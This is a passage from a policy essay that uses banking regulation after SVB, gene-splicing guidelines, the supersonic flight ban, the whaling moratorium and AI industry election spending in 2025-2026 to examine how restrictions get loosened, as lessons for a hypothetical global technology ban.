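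A single AI guardian would leave builders no rival enforcer to switch to. But they could still choose a lenient regulator if the amendment body let each member state license exemptions on its own territory. A state that issued licences easily would attract builders, along with their taxes and jobs, and the other states would share the danger.

### Earlier booms

In *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, looked for the same pattern in ten of the most notorious financial booms and busts since the eighteenth century. Dagher found that governments tended to loosen rules, subsidise credit and supervise more lightly during booms, which made the booms bigger. Crashes then produced a political backlash and stricter rules, some of which did not survive the next boom.

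Banking rules tend to weaken in a boom for several reasons. Few loans go bad, so the rules seem to prevent nothing, and anyone who wants to keep them has to argue from a crisis that younger voters and officials may not remember. Banks have more money for lobbying. Homeowners and politicians also benefit from the boom, so the public may want easier credit.

Dagher chose his cases because they ended badly, so his study leaves out countries that loosened their rules during a boom and had no crash. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often loosening leads to disaster. It is better evidence about when governments loosen rules.

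### The law of 2018 and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter standards on banks with at least $50 billion of assets. In 2015 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $40 billion and was growing quickly. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate to raise the threshold. He argued that SVB posed no risk to the financial system and that complying with the standards would leave it less money to lend to innovative companies. SVB spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying over the next few years.

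Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, with votes from both parties. The Congressional Budget Office had warned that the change would slightly increase the chance of a large bank failing. SVB was one of about two dozen banks that stood to benefit, and many of them lobbied, so the law might well have passed without SVB's lobbying.

The new law let the Federal Reserve keep strict standards for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019 it chose lighter ones, under a policy known as tailoring. It had also raised the threshold for its closer supervision of large banks from $50 billion to $100 billion. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, the higher threshold delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Between 2017 and 2020, supervisors reduced the hours they scheduled for SVB by more than 40%, partly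 because of the pandemic, even though the bank was growing rapidly.

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of its new deposits into long-term bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A $100 bond that pays 1.5% a year for ten years is worth only about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. In March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day.

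The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, then its own supervisors, who had noticed many of the problems but acted too slowly. It also blamed tailoring and a less assertive style of supervision. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required this.

The review also estimated how SVB would have fared under the old rules, which would have required it to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. SVB would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, and would have had to address the shortfall. Closing that gap would not have covered a run on 85% of the bank's deposits, so the old rules would have helped mainly by forcing SVB to fix its problems earlier. The review acknowledged that SVB might have kept its size and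 foreign business small enough to avoid some of the old rules.

Earlier stress tests might not have helped much either. These tests estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, and the Federal Reserve's main scenario in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, whereas SVB failed because rates rose.

### Two investigations of the same failure

In 2026 the Federal Reserve published findings from a second investigation into the 2023 bank failures, done by the consulting firm Starling. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had been calling for one since 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* notes that Fed staff had done the first investigation in a hurry and with a limited scope. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer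 doing nothing than risking a mistake. Bowman said that the 2018 law's tailoring mandate had not caused the delays in supervision.

Senators objected to the choice of Starling as investigator. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they wrote that Starling appeared to be deeply connected to Randal Quarles, Trump's first vice chair for supervision and the architect of the 2019 changes. Bowman had voted for those changes. By September the Federal Reserve had not released Starling's full report, so outsiders could not check its reasoning.

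The two investigations conflict less than the argument about them suggests, because supervisors could have been too cautious for reasons unrelated to the 2018 law while the weaker liquidity rules still left SVB more fragile. It also matters whether the law itself or the Federal Reserve's way of applying it was at fault. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, blames decisions by the Federal Reserve's board. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues instead that inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises were more to blame than the 2018 law.

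Neither investigation was fully independent of the dispute. Michael Barr, who led the first, wanted stricter rules, and Bowman wanted lighter ones. An amendment body that had loosened a ban would have the same conflict of interest if it appointed the investigators of a later accident.

### The fight over Basel III

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs its losses. A bank with $100 of loans and $10 of capital can lose up to $10 and still repay its depositors. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators from many countries agreed on stricter capital standards, known as Basel III. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed rules to put the final part of Basel III into effect. They estimated that the rules would raise the affected banks' main capital requirement by 16%.

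Banks ran television advertisements against the proposal and argued that it would make loans more expensive and harder to get. Suppose a bank has to raise its capital from $10 to $11.60 per $100 of loans. If shareholders expect a return of 10% a year and deposits and debt cost 4%, the extra $1.60 of capital costs the bank about 10 cents a year. Passing this on to borrowers would add roughly 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate, or about $290 a year on a $300,000 mortgage.

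That average includes larger increases for some kinds of lending, including mortgages with small down payments. Civil rights and housing groups joined the banks in objecting to this part of the plan. Strict rules can also push lending towards companies that aren't banks. *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight* summarises Bowman's testimony that banks' share of new mortgages fell from about 60% in 2008 to 35% in 2023. Capital rules are only one possible reason, but if they were a major one, they moved some of the risk to less regulated lenders instead of removing it.

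In 2024 Barr outlined a milder version that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9%, but it never took effect. Donald Trump won the election that November, and Bowman took over from Barr in 2025. In March 2026 the regulators issued new proposals that rescinded the 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new rules were still not final on 1 December 2026, when Bowman told Congress she expected to finish them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In this dispute the compromise that Peltzman's model predicts did not last, and the banks did better by waiting for new officials.

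Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 in September to publish its stress-test models and scenarios for comment every year and to average the results over two years. Banks will find it easier to spot mistakes in the models and to arrange their assets to suit a test they have seen in advance. Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%, according to Once.

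The Federal Reserve is working on a plan to automatically adjust the dollar limits in some of its rules every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). If the economy grew by 5% a year in cash terms, a $100 billion limit would become about $128 billion at the first adjustment. This makes sense for banks, because a bank of a given size matters less in a larger economy. The same adjustment would be dangerous in a ban on making viruses, because economic growth doesn't make a virus less deadly.

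### What the cycle depends on

A society can correct its mistakes in bank regulation after each crisis, but only if it survives the crisis. The United States lost more than eight million jobs in the crisis of 2008, but its government could still borrow, rescue the banks and write new rules. If a society loosened its ban on a technology and that technology then killed most people, there would be no chance to tighten the ban again.

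People also have to see the crisis and connect it to the rules. A bank failure has a date, a list of losses and records that investigators can demand. Loosening a technology ban might raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% with no visible effect. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would still be about 82%, and builders could cite each quiet year as a reason to loosen the ban further.

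SVB's failure was both survivable and visible, but it did not lead to stricter capital rules that lasted. The government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits within two days, including the 94% that were uninsured. This probably prevented a wider panic. It also meant few voters lost money, so the public had little reason to keep watching while the banks fought the new rules.

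## Gene splicing, supersonic flight and whaling: three restrictions with a way to relax them

Reactor companies, drug makers and banks are allowed to operate if they meet certain conditions. A technology ban would instead forbid an activity until a particular body agreed to allow it. The restrictions on gene splicing, supersonic flight and whaling are closer to such a ban.

| Restriction | Who can relax it | How they decide | Position in late 2026 |
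|---|---|---|---|
| American guidelines on gene splicing, 1976 | The director of the National Institutes of Health | One official decides after taking advice | Mostly gone by 1982 |
| Ban on civil supersonic flight over US land, 1973 | The Federal Aviation Administration | The agency proposes a rule, takes comments and then decides | Repeal proposed |
| Moratorium on commercial whaling, 1982 | The International Whaling Commission | Three quarters of the members voting must agree | Still in force |

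### Gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means cutting a gene out of one organism and joining it to the DNA of another, often a bacterium that then copies it. Researchers learned to do this in the early 1970s. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that nearly all the work could resume with precautions that matched the suspected danger.

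The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. They also banned a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning the genes for the deadliest toxins. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants, but companies did not have to follow them.

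The NIH director could change the guidelines without asking Congress. At first, almost everyone on the committee that advised the director was a scientist. From 1979 the committee was larger and had more outsiders, and the director had to publish proposed changes and invite comments. The NIH also both promoted the research and policed it, a conflict of interest that Congress had tried to remove from nuclear power.

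Researchers wanted lighter rules because the precautions slowed them down while rivals abroad continued their work, and companies soon wanted the same. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of gene splicing, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists made human insulin in bacteria. Yi's *The Recombinant University* traces how market forces and legal changes turned Bay Area biology into a business during these years. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on gene splicing, some of which would have extended the guidelines to companies. Scientific societies lobbied against the strictest, and none passed.

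The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted some experiments and moved many others to lower levels of containment. Another in 1980 allowed most work with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, under the lightest precautions. Around the same time, Genentech and its partner Eli Lilly got permission to grow their insulin bacteria in batches above the usual 10-litre limit. By about 1982, the NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to committees at the laboratories.

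The usual defence of these changes is that the evidence had improved. In 1975 British researchers reported that K-12 fed to volunteers disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman told the NIH that they unanimously thought splicing could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then deliberately tried to produce the feared accident by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice in tiny doses, into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria spread the virus very poorly. Injecting certain forms of the spliced DNA directly did infect some mice, but much less readily than the virus itself did.

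The historian Susan Wright rejects the idea that policy simply followed the science. Her *Molecular Politics* (1994) compares American and British policy and stresses the interests of scientists and industry. In her account, much uncertainty remained when the controls were lifted, and the question had narrowed. People had first worried about many hazards, but the widely quoted Falmouth conclusion was about epidemics caused by K-12. It left open whether spliced genes might pass from K-12 to hardier gut bacteria, or whether a laboratory worker might fall ill without infecting anyone else. Science for the People raised similar doubts in *Dealing With Experts*, noting that experts increasingly disagreed in public and asking how ordinary people could share in the decision.

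The timing partly supports Wright. The polyoma results were published in March 1979, two months after the first big relaxation, so they can't be the whole reason for it (although NIH officials may have heard early results). Commercial pressure doesn't explain everything either. Most of the researchers who wanted lighter rules in 1977 had no company shares, and the Falmouth specialists mostly worked on infections and had less to gain from splicing than molecular biologists.

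By Carpenter and Moss's test, the relaxation of the gene-splicing rules is hard to call capture. People with a stake in the change pushed for it and got it. But half a century of splicing has produced insulin and vaccines and no known epidemic, so the relaxation probably served the public too. As with the new reactors, though, a clean record can't rule out that people ran a small risk of disaster and were lucky.

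Unlike an absolute ban, the guidelines let researchers do most of the suspect experiments, including the polyoma test, in sealed laboratories. Researchers could therefore gather evidence about the danger while the restriction was still in force.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government had military jets make about 1,250 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, attributes the ban to such public opinion surveys. The FAA acknowledged at the time that the rule might change, according to Greenberg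 Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

For decades hardly anyone tried to change the ban. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the British-French Concorde flew mostly over the Atlantic until it retired in 2003. The ban's first 40 years are therefore weak evidence of whether it could withstand pressure from a determined aircraft maker.

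Boom Supersonic, a start-up founded in 2014, wants to build a supersonic airliner but has never carried a passenger. According to the theory of lobbying, such a company is at a disadvantage because it has no sales revenue to pay for a campaign and few workers or suppliers whose votes a politician might want. But airlines had placed early orders, investors had put in hundreds of millions of dollars, and Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, campaigned publicly for repeal of the ban. He also backed a bill to require repeal, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025.

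The ban had an exception that let companies get special authorization for supersonic test flights, and in 2021 the FAA made it easier to apply. Boom used such an authorization to fly its small XB-1, which BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) calls the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier. It did so in January 2025 and flew supersonic again in February, and Boom announced that no audible boom had reached the ground.

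Donald Trump signed an executive order in June 2025 telling the FAA to repeal the ban. PRIA (2025), a site that summarises federal rules, lists a 180-day deadline, which passed in early December. The FAA missed it by almost seven months and then published only a proposal. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports that officials cited Boom's February flight and NASA research as evidence that quiet supersonic flight works.

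The proposal replaces the speed limit with a noise limit. An airliner could fly supersonic over land if the pressure of its boom at the surface was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. Pilots would at first meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, which depends on temperature. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second in air at 15°C but at about 295 in the colder air 11 kilometres up. A jet flying at that height at just under 340 metres per second is going about 1.15 times the local speed of sound. Its shock wave speeds up and bends as it descends into warmer air, and on a still day it turns back upwards before reaching the ground.

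The permitted gain in speed is therefore modest. Mach 1.15 is about a third faster than an ordinary airliner, whereas Concorde flew at Mach 2. Boom would get a useful part of what it wanted while people on the ground kept most of their protection, much as Peltzman's model predicts. The proposal covers only cruising noise and leaves take-off and landing to later rules, which Greenberg Traurig says the FAA must finish by June 2027.

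Some of the evidence comes from the companies that would benefit. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FAA relies largely on collected data and manufacturers' statements, and an operator could show that it met the limit by "measurement, modeling, or other methods". An optimistic model might underestimate the boom on a windy day. But anybody under the flight path with the right microphone could detect the error, and the FAA could withdraw its permission. The harm until then would be some lost sleep and broken windows. A mistake about an engineered virus would be much harder to catch in time.

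Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) lists "increased interest in civil supersonic flight" among the other stated reasons. This comes close to treating a company's wish to build a banned technology as a reason to permit it. Organised opposition seems to have been slight. AAAE, the trade association for airport managers, whose members deal with noise complaints, had not yet decided whether to comment when it issued its *Regulatory Alert*.

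So an industry that barely exists can get a ban reconsidered, although nobody can say how much Boom's lobbying contributed. The president was loosening many rules that year and might have issued the order without it. Boom was also better placed than a builder whose product is illegal everywhere, because it could always plan to sell airliners for ocean routes. In December 2025 it raised another $300 million alongside a plan to sell turbines to data centres. Other start-ups also use the test exception. In January 2026 Hermeus asked the FAA (2026) for permission to make up to seven supersonic test flights with an uncrewed aircraft over a missile range in New Mexico.

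The comment period closed on 17 August 2026, and the ban was still in force later that month, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). No final rule appears to have followed by early December. Congress could also settle the matter, since the 2025 bill was still pending.

### The whaling moratorium and its voting rule

The restriction on whaling is the closest of the three to a worldwide technology ban, because many governments share the power to lift it. Governments created the International Whaling Commission (IWC) after whalers had exhausted one species after another. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946, Centre for International Law copy) aims both to conserve whales and to allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". Any government may join by notifying the United States, even if it has no whalers or coast, and each member has one vote.

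The International Whaling Commission can pass a non-binding resolution by simple majority, but changing its binding rules takes three quarters of the members voting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024). In 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit to zero from 1986. The proposal needed 24 votes, and opponents of whaling had reached that number partly by encouraging countries with no whaling industry to join.

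The same rule has protected the moratorium ever since. A proposal passes only if it gets at least three votes in favour for each vote against. Fewer than 80 governments usually vote, so 20 votes against are usually enough to block a proposal to end the moratorium.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Moratorium on commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 24 | Passed |
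| 2006 | Declaration that the moratorium is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 33 | Passed, not binding |
| 2018 | Japan's plan to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 | Failed |
| 2024 | Resolution supporting the moratorium | 37 | 12 | 25 | Passed, not binding |
| 2024 | South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 40 | 14 | 41 | Failed |
| 2026 | South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 39 | 18 | 43 | Failed |

The 2006 declaration shows how much the voting threshold can matter. Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a campaigners' press release, called the vote a historic change because it gave the whaling side its first majority in a quarter of a century. The moratorium might have ended within a year or two under a simple-majority rule, but the whaling side was 16 votes short of what the actual rule required.

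The rule also protects whalers from new restrictions. Correio do Brasil's *Fracassa proposta para criação de santuário de baleias no Atlântico Sul* (2026) reports that the South Atlantic sanctuary failed by four votes at the meeting in Hobart, Australia, in autumn 2026. Greenpeace said that some supporters were absent, and by the newspaper's count only 67 of the 89 members were there. The sanctuary would have passed if four opponents had changed sides. With all 18 still opposed, it needed 54 votes in favour, so 15 more supporters would have had to attend.

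Whaling countries have often asked for less than full repeal of the ban. In 1993, Norway wanted a new category for small-scale coastal whaling, outside the ban on big factory ships, and Japan wanted an emergency allocation of minke whales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whaling Nations Try to Chip Away at International Commission Ban*. In 2010, commission members negotiated a compromise that would have allowed limited catches for ten years, but the talks collapsed. In 2018, Japan proposed catch limits for abundant species and a move towards simple-majority voting on those limits. The voting change would have meant Japan needed far fewer allies for each later request.

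### Aid and votes

Japan recruited allies for decades, many of them small Caribbean, Pacific and African countries that have never hunted whales commercially. In 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told Australian television that Japan had to use diplomacy and promises of development aid to win support at the commission. A year earlier Dominica's environment minister had resigned, complaining that his government had given in to Japanese pressure over a sanctuary vote. The Japanese government denied buying votes.

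In 2012 the political scientists Jonathan Strand and John Tuman reported a link between Japanese aid and voting with Japan at the commission. In 2015 the economist Christian Dippel tracked changes in countries' voting over time and also found that aid and votes moved together. His method is stronger because it rules out fixed differences between countries. For example, an island that lives from fishing might attract Japanese fisheries aid and also dislike bans on hunting at sea, without either causing the other.

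Even so, a link can't show whether the aid persuaded a government or rewarded one that already agreed. The case is still stronger than most allegations of capture, because Komatsu's remark is a statement of intent from inside the donor government and the pattern of aid fits it.

Votes at the commission could be bought for little money because most members had so little at stake. Opponents of whaling took advantage of this too. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, a supporter of whales found that Belize's £10,000 annual subscription had lapsed and paid it, and the anti-whaling side then won a crucial vote by one. A technology ban would give every member's citizens a stake in the outcome, but they might not know it, and a small country could still think a new harbour was a good bargain for its vote.

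Voters at home do not always agree with the bargain. *Whose Whales?*, an article by an Antiguan conservationist (Gilkes, 2026), cites a June 2026 survey in which about two thirds of people in Antigua and Barbuda opposed commercial whaling. Their government nevertheless submitted resolutions to reopen the question in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and has mentioned its long diplomatic relationship with Japan when defending its position. Few voters choose a prime minister based on whaling policy, so the majority's opinion puts little pressure on him.

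### Whether the moratorium should have lasted

The supermajority requirement also protected the moratorium after some of the original reasons for it had weakened. The convention requires changes to be based on science. EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban* reports that the commission's Scientific Committee suggested in 1992 that minke whales in the Antarctic and North Atlantic could sustain some hunting. Estimates at the time put the number of minke whales in three regions at about 870,000, and the proposed catch was 2,000 a year, or roughly 0.2%. The commission refused, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest the following year.

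Supporters of the moratorium answered that the method for setting catches was not ready and that whalers had a long record of cheating. Later surveys gave them some support, and the commission's scientists substantially lowered their estimate of the number of Antarctic minke whales. Many supporters also think killing whales is cruel however many there are, but the 1946 convention doesn't mention cruelty. To a whaler, environmental groups had captured the IWC, a body that governments set up to manage an industry. Carpenter and Moss's definition allows for this, but calling it capture depends on treating the convention's original aims as the public interest, and most member governments no longer share those aims.

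### How whaling countries got around the vote

Countries that lost the vote could continue whaling because a member that objects to a new rule within the time limit is not bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), members complained that Norway had raised its catch limit again after three earlier resolutions asking it to stop. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) records that when the commission closed the Southern Ocean to whaling in 1994, Japan objected to the closure for Antarctic minke whales. Japan was the only member with a fleet hunting those whales, and its objection exempted it from the closure for that species.

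Iceland left the commission in 1992 and came back ten years later with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. Several members protested, and Mexico announced that it would not regard Iceland as a member, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. But the commission accepted Iceland's return by a single vote, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan found one way after another around the moratorium on commercial whaling as each became less useful. It first objected to the moratorium, but withdrew the objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It then used a clause that lets any government permit whaling for research, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research, so Japan designed a smaller one. In September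 2018 its plan to allow some commercial whaling failed, and three months later it announced that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July 2019, the day after its membership ended.

These outlets weakened the moratorium but did not make it ineffective. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimates in *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) that Japan, Norway and Iceland had killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986. But the yearly total fell 82%, from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023, according to Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight*. Of the 2023 catch, 550 whales were taken under objections or reservations or in breach of the rules, and countries outside the commission took another 294.

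The outlets probably also reduced the pressure on the vote. Japan had less reason to pay for allies once it could hunt without them, and it gave up its own vote when it left the commission. The whaling side looked weaker at the next meetings. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that only 12 countries voted against the 2024 resolution, and Norway was the only whaling country among them. Antigua's proposal that year was withdrawn. A campaigner quoted in eNCA's *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru* argued that Japan still influenced the commission from outside, since countries that eat no whale meat kept supporting whaling.

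At the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart, Antigua proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial whaling. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo supported it. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that the proposal was dropped on the last day. OceanCare, a conservation group, credits strong opposition from other members in its statement *IWC70*, and adds that Antigua also tried and failed to block an increase in the commission's budget.

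The moratorium may also have survived because whaling was no longer worth much. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year in the early 1960s and eat a few thousand now, and the government has subsidised the fleet. An industry like that can pay for a few allies but not for most of the world. People who wanted to build a valuable new technology would have much more to spend.

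An AI guardian that enforced a ban everywhere would close every one of these outlets. No state could escape the ban by objecting, calling its project research or leaving, so the vote would be the only lawful way to get the technology. To illustrate the effect with the lottery model of lobbying used earlier, suppose full repeal is worth $100 million to a builder, but it can already earn $60 million through an outlet. Winning the vote then adds only $40 million. Against a defender with $50 million at stake, the builder spends about $10 million and has a 40/90, or 44%, chance of winning. If the guardian closes the outlet, the whole $100 million depends on the vote. The builder then spends about $22 million, and its chance of winning rises to 100/150, or 67%.

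Leaving the outlets open would relieve that pressure but also allow some harm, and how much depends on what the ban is meant to prevent. After Japan left the whaling commission, it caught a few hundred whales a year, whereas a country that left a ban on engineered viruses could start a pandemic in all the countries that stayed.

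## AI law in 2025 and 2026: the industry's campaign for lighter rules

No country has banned the most capable AI systems, but governments have begun to regulate the companies that build them. Some of those companies and their investors have campaigned for lighter rules. They are in much the same position as would-be builders facing an amendment body. Unlike in the reactor and whaling cases, a rich company in the same industry has also paid for a campaign for stricter rules.

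### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Stan's earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), describes a plan to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them.

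The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic, another leading AI company. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money did not go towards elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift that covers a group's other costs frees other donors' money for campaigning.

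Both networks have one arm for each party. Sledge traces the model to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules and supported friendly ones from either party. Such a fund can influence even politicians it never targets, because they know it could attack them.

### The midterm elections

The most expensive fight was over a seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

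Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores, whom it had singled out, but did not get a friendlier member of Congress. Other state legislators may still have learned that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", attention that lobbyists working quietly would want to avoid. The race is also poor evidence that the side that spends more wins, since Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost.

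The AI networks were more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The largest sum its allies spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

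Spending on a safe seat can't change who wins it, but it does make a super PAC's record look better. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows how this helped the record of Fairshake, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The money may not be wasted, because a safe member of Congress will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped. Stigler described this exchange of resources for favours, and election results can't show whether the spending won any.

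White's earlier count, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto money dominates these totals, with Fairshake spending $58.6 million on three losing Republicans, so they are fairly weak evidence about AI money alone.

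The losses also came in a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, including those backed by Public First. Some would probably have lost with or without AI money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, but its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else voters disliked.

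The ballot measures on data centres are easier to interpret because people voted on the buildings themselves. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But people living near a data centre may worry about noise, water and electricity bills. In a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, mostly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. People who vote against a data centre near their homes might not vote the same way to prevent a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe.

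### How much the industry spent

Published totals for the AI industry's election money range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different things.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors | Campaign Legal Center |
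| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, from White's tracker |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | Sledge |

About $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI and matches the third row. The $180 million figure is larger because it counts money given, not money spent on candidates. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and some of the other gifts, like Anthropic's, were not meant for campaigning.

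The figures for spending on Bores also differ. Sledge counts $21.3 million for and against him, while Stan's two figures add up to about $23 million. By either count, the two networks spent around two fifths of their primary money on him.

The money can still be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

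### Lobbyists

Campaign spending rises around elections, but lobbying continues all year. Public Citizen, the group that criticised fast drug approvals, searched federal disclosure forms for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. Its study, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted every lobbyist who reported working on one of these subjects at least once in a year.

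| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists working on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Organisations that hired them | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyists who mentioned data centres | 68 | 406 |

One lobbyist can work for many clients. There were 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings in 2025, and 82% were for companies or their trade associations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

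Tanglis and O'Grady think this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but their numbers can't establish that. A lobbyist who spent one afternoon on AI counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, and the forms don't show whether a client wanted stricter or lighter rules. A hospital, for example, might only want insurers to pay for an AI scanner. Congress also passes few bills on any subject. On the other hand, the count misses lobbyists who described their work in vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure".

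The study does show that unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for only 18% of the pairings, so a legislator who asks for advice on AI will mostly get it from business. Public First's millions did little to change this, because opposing one super PAC in a primary costs much less than matching a thousand organisations in Washington.

### Attempts to override state laws

With little federal law on AI, the states wrote their own laws. The industry mainly asked for pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. A good argument for pre-emption is that a company selling the same model everywhere would otherwise have to follow a different set of rules in each state. But pre-emption loosens the rules if the federal standard is weaker than the state laws it replaces, and it loosens them most if there is no federal standard.

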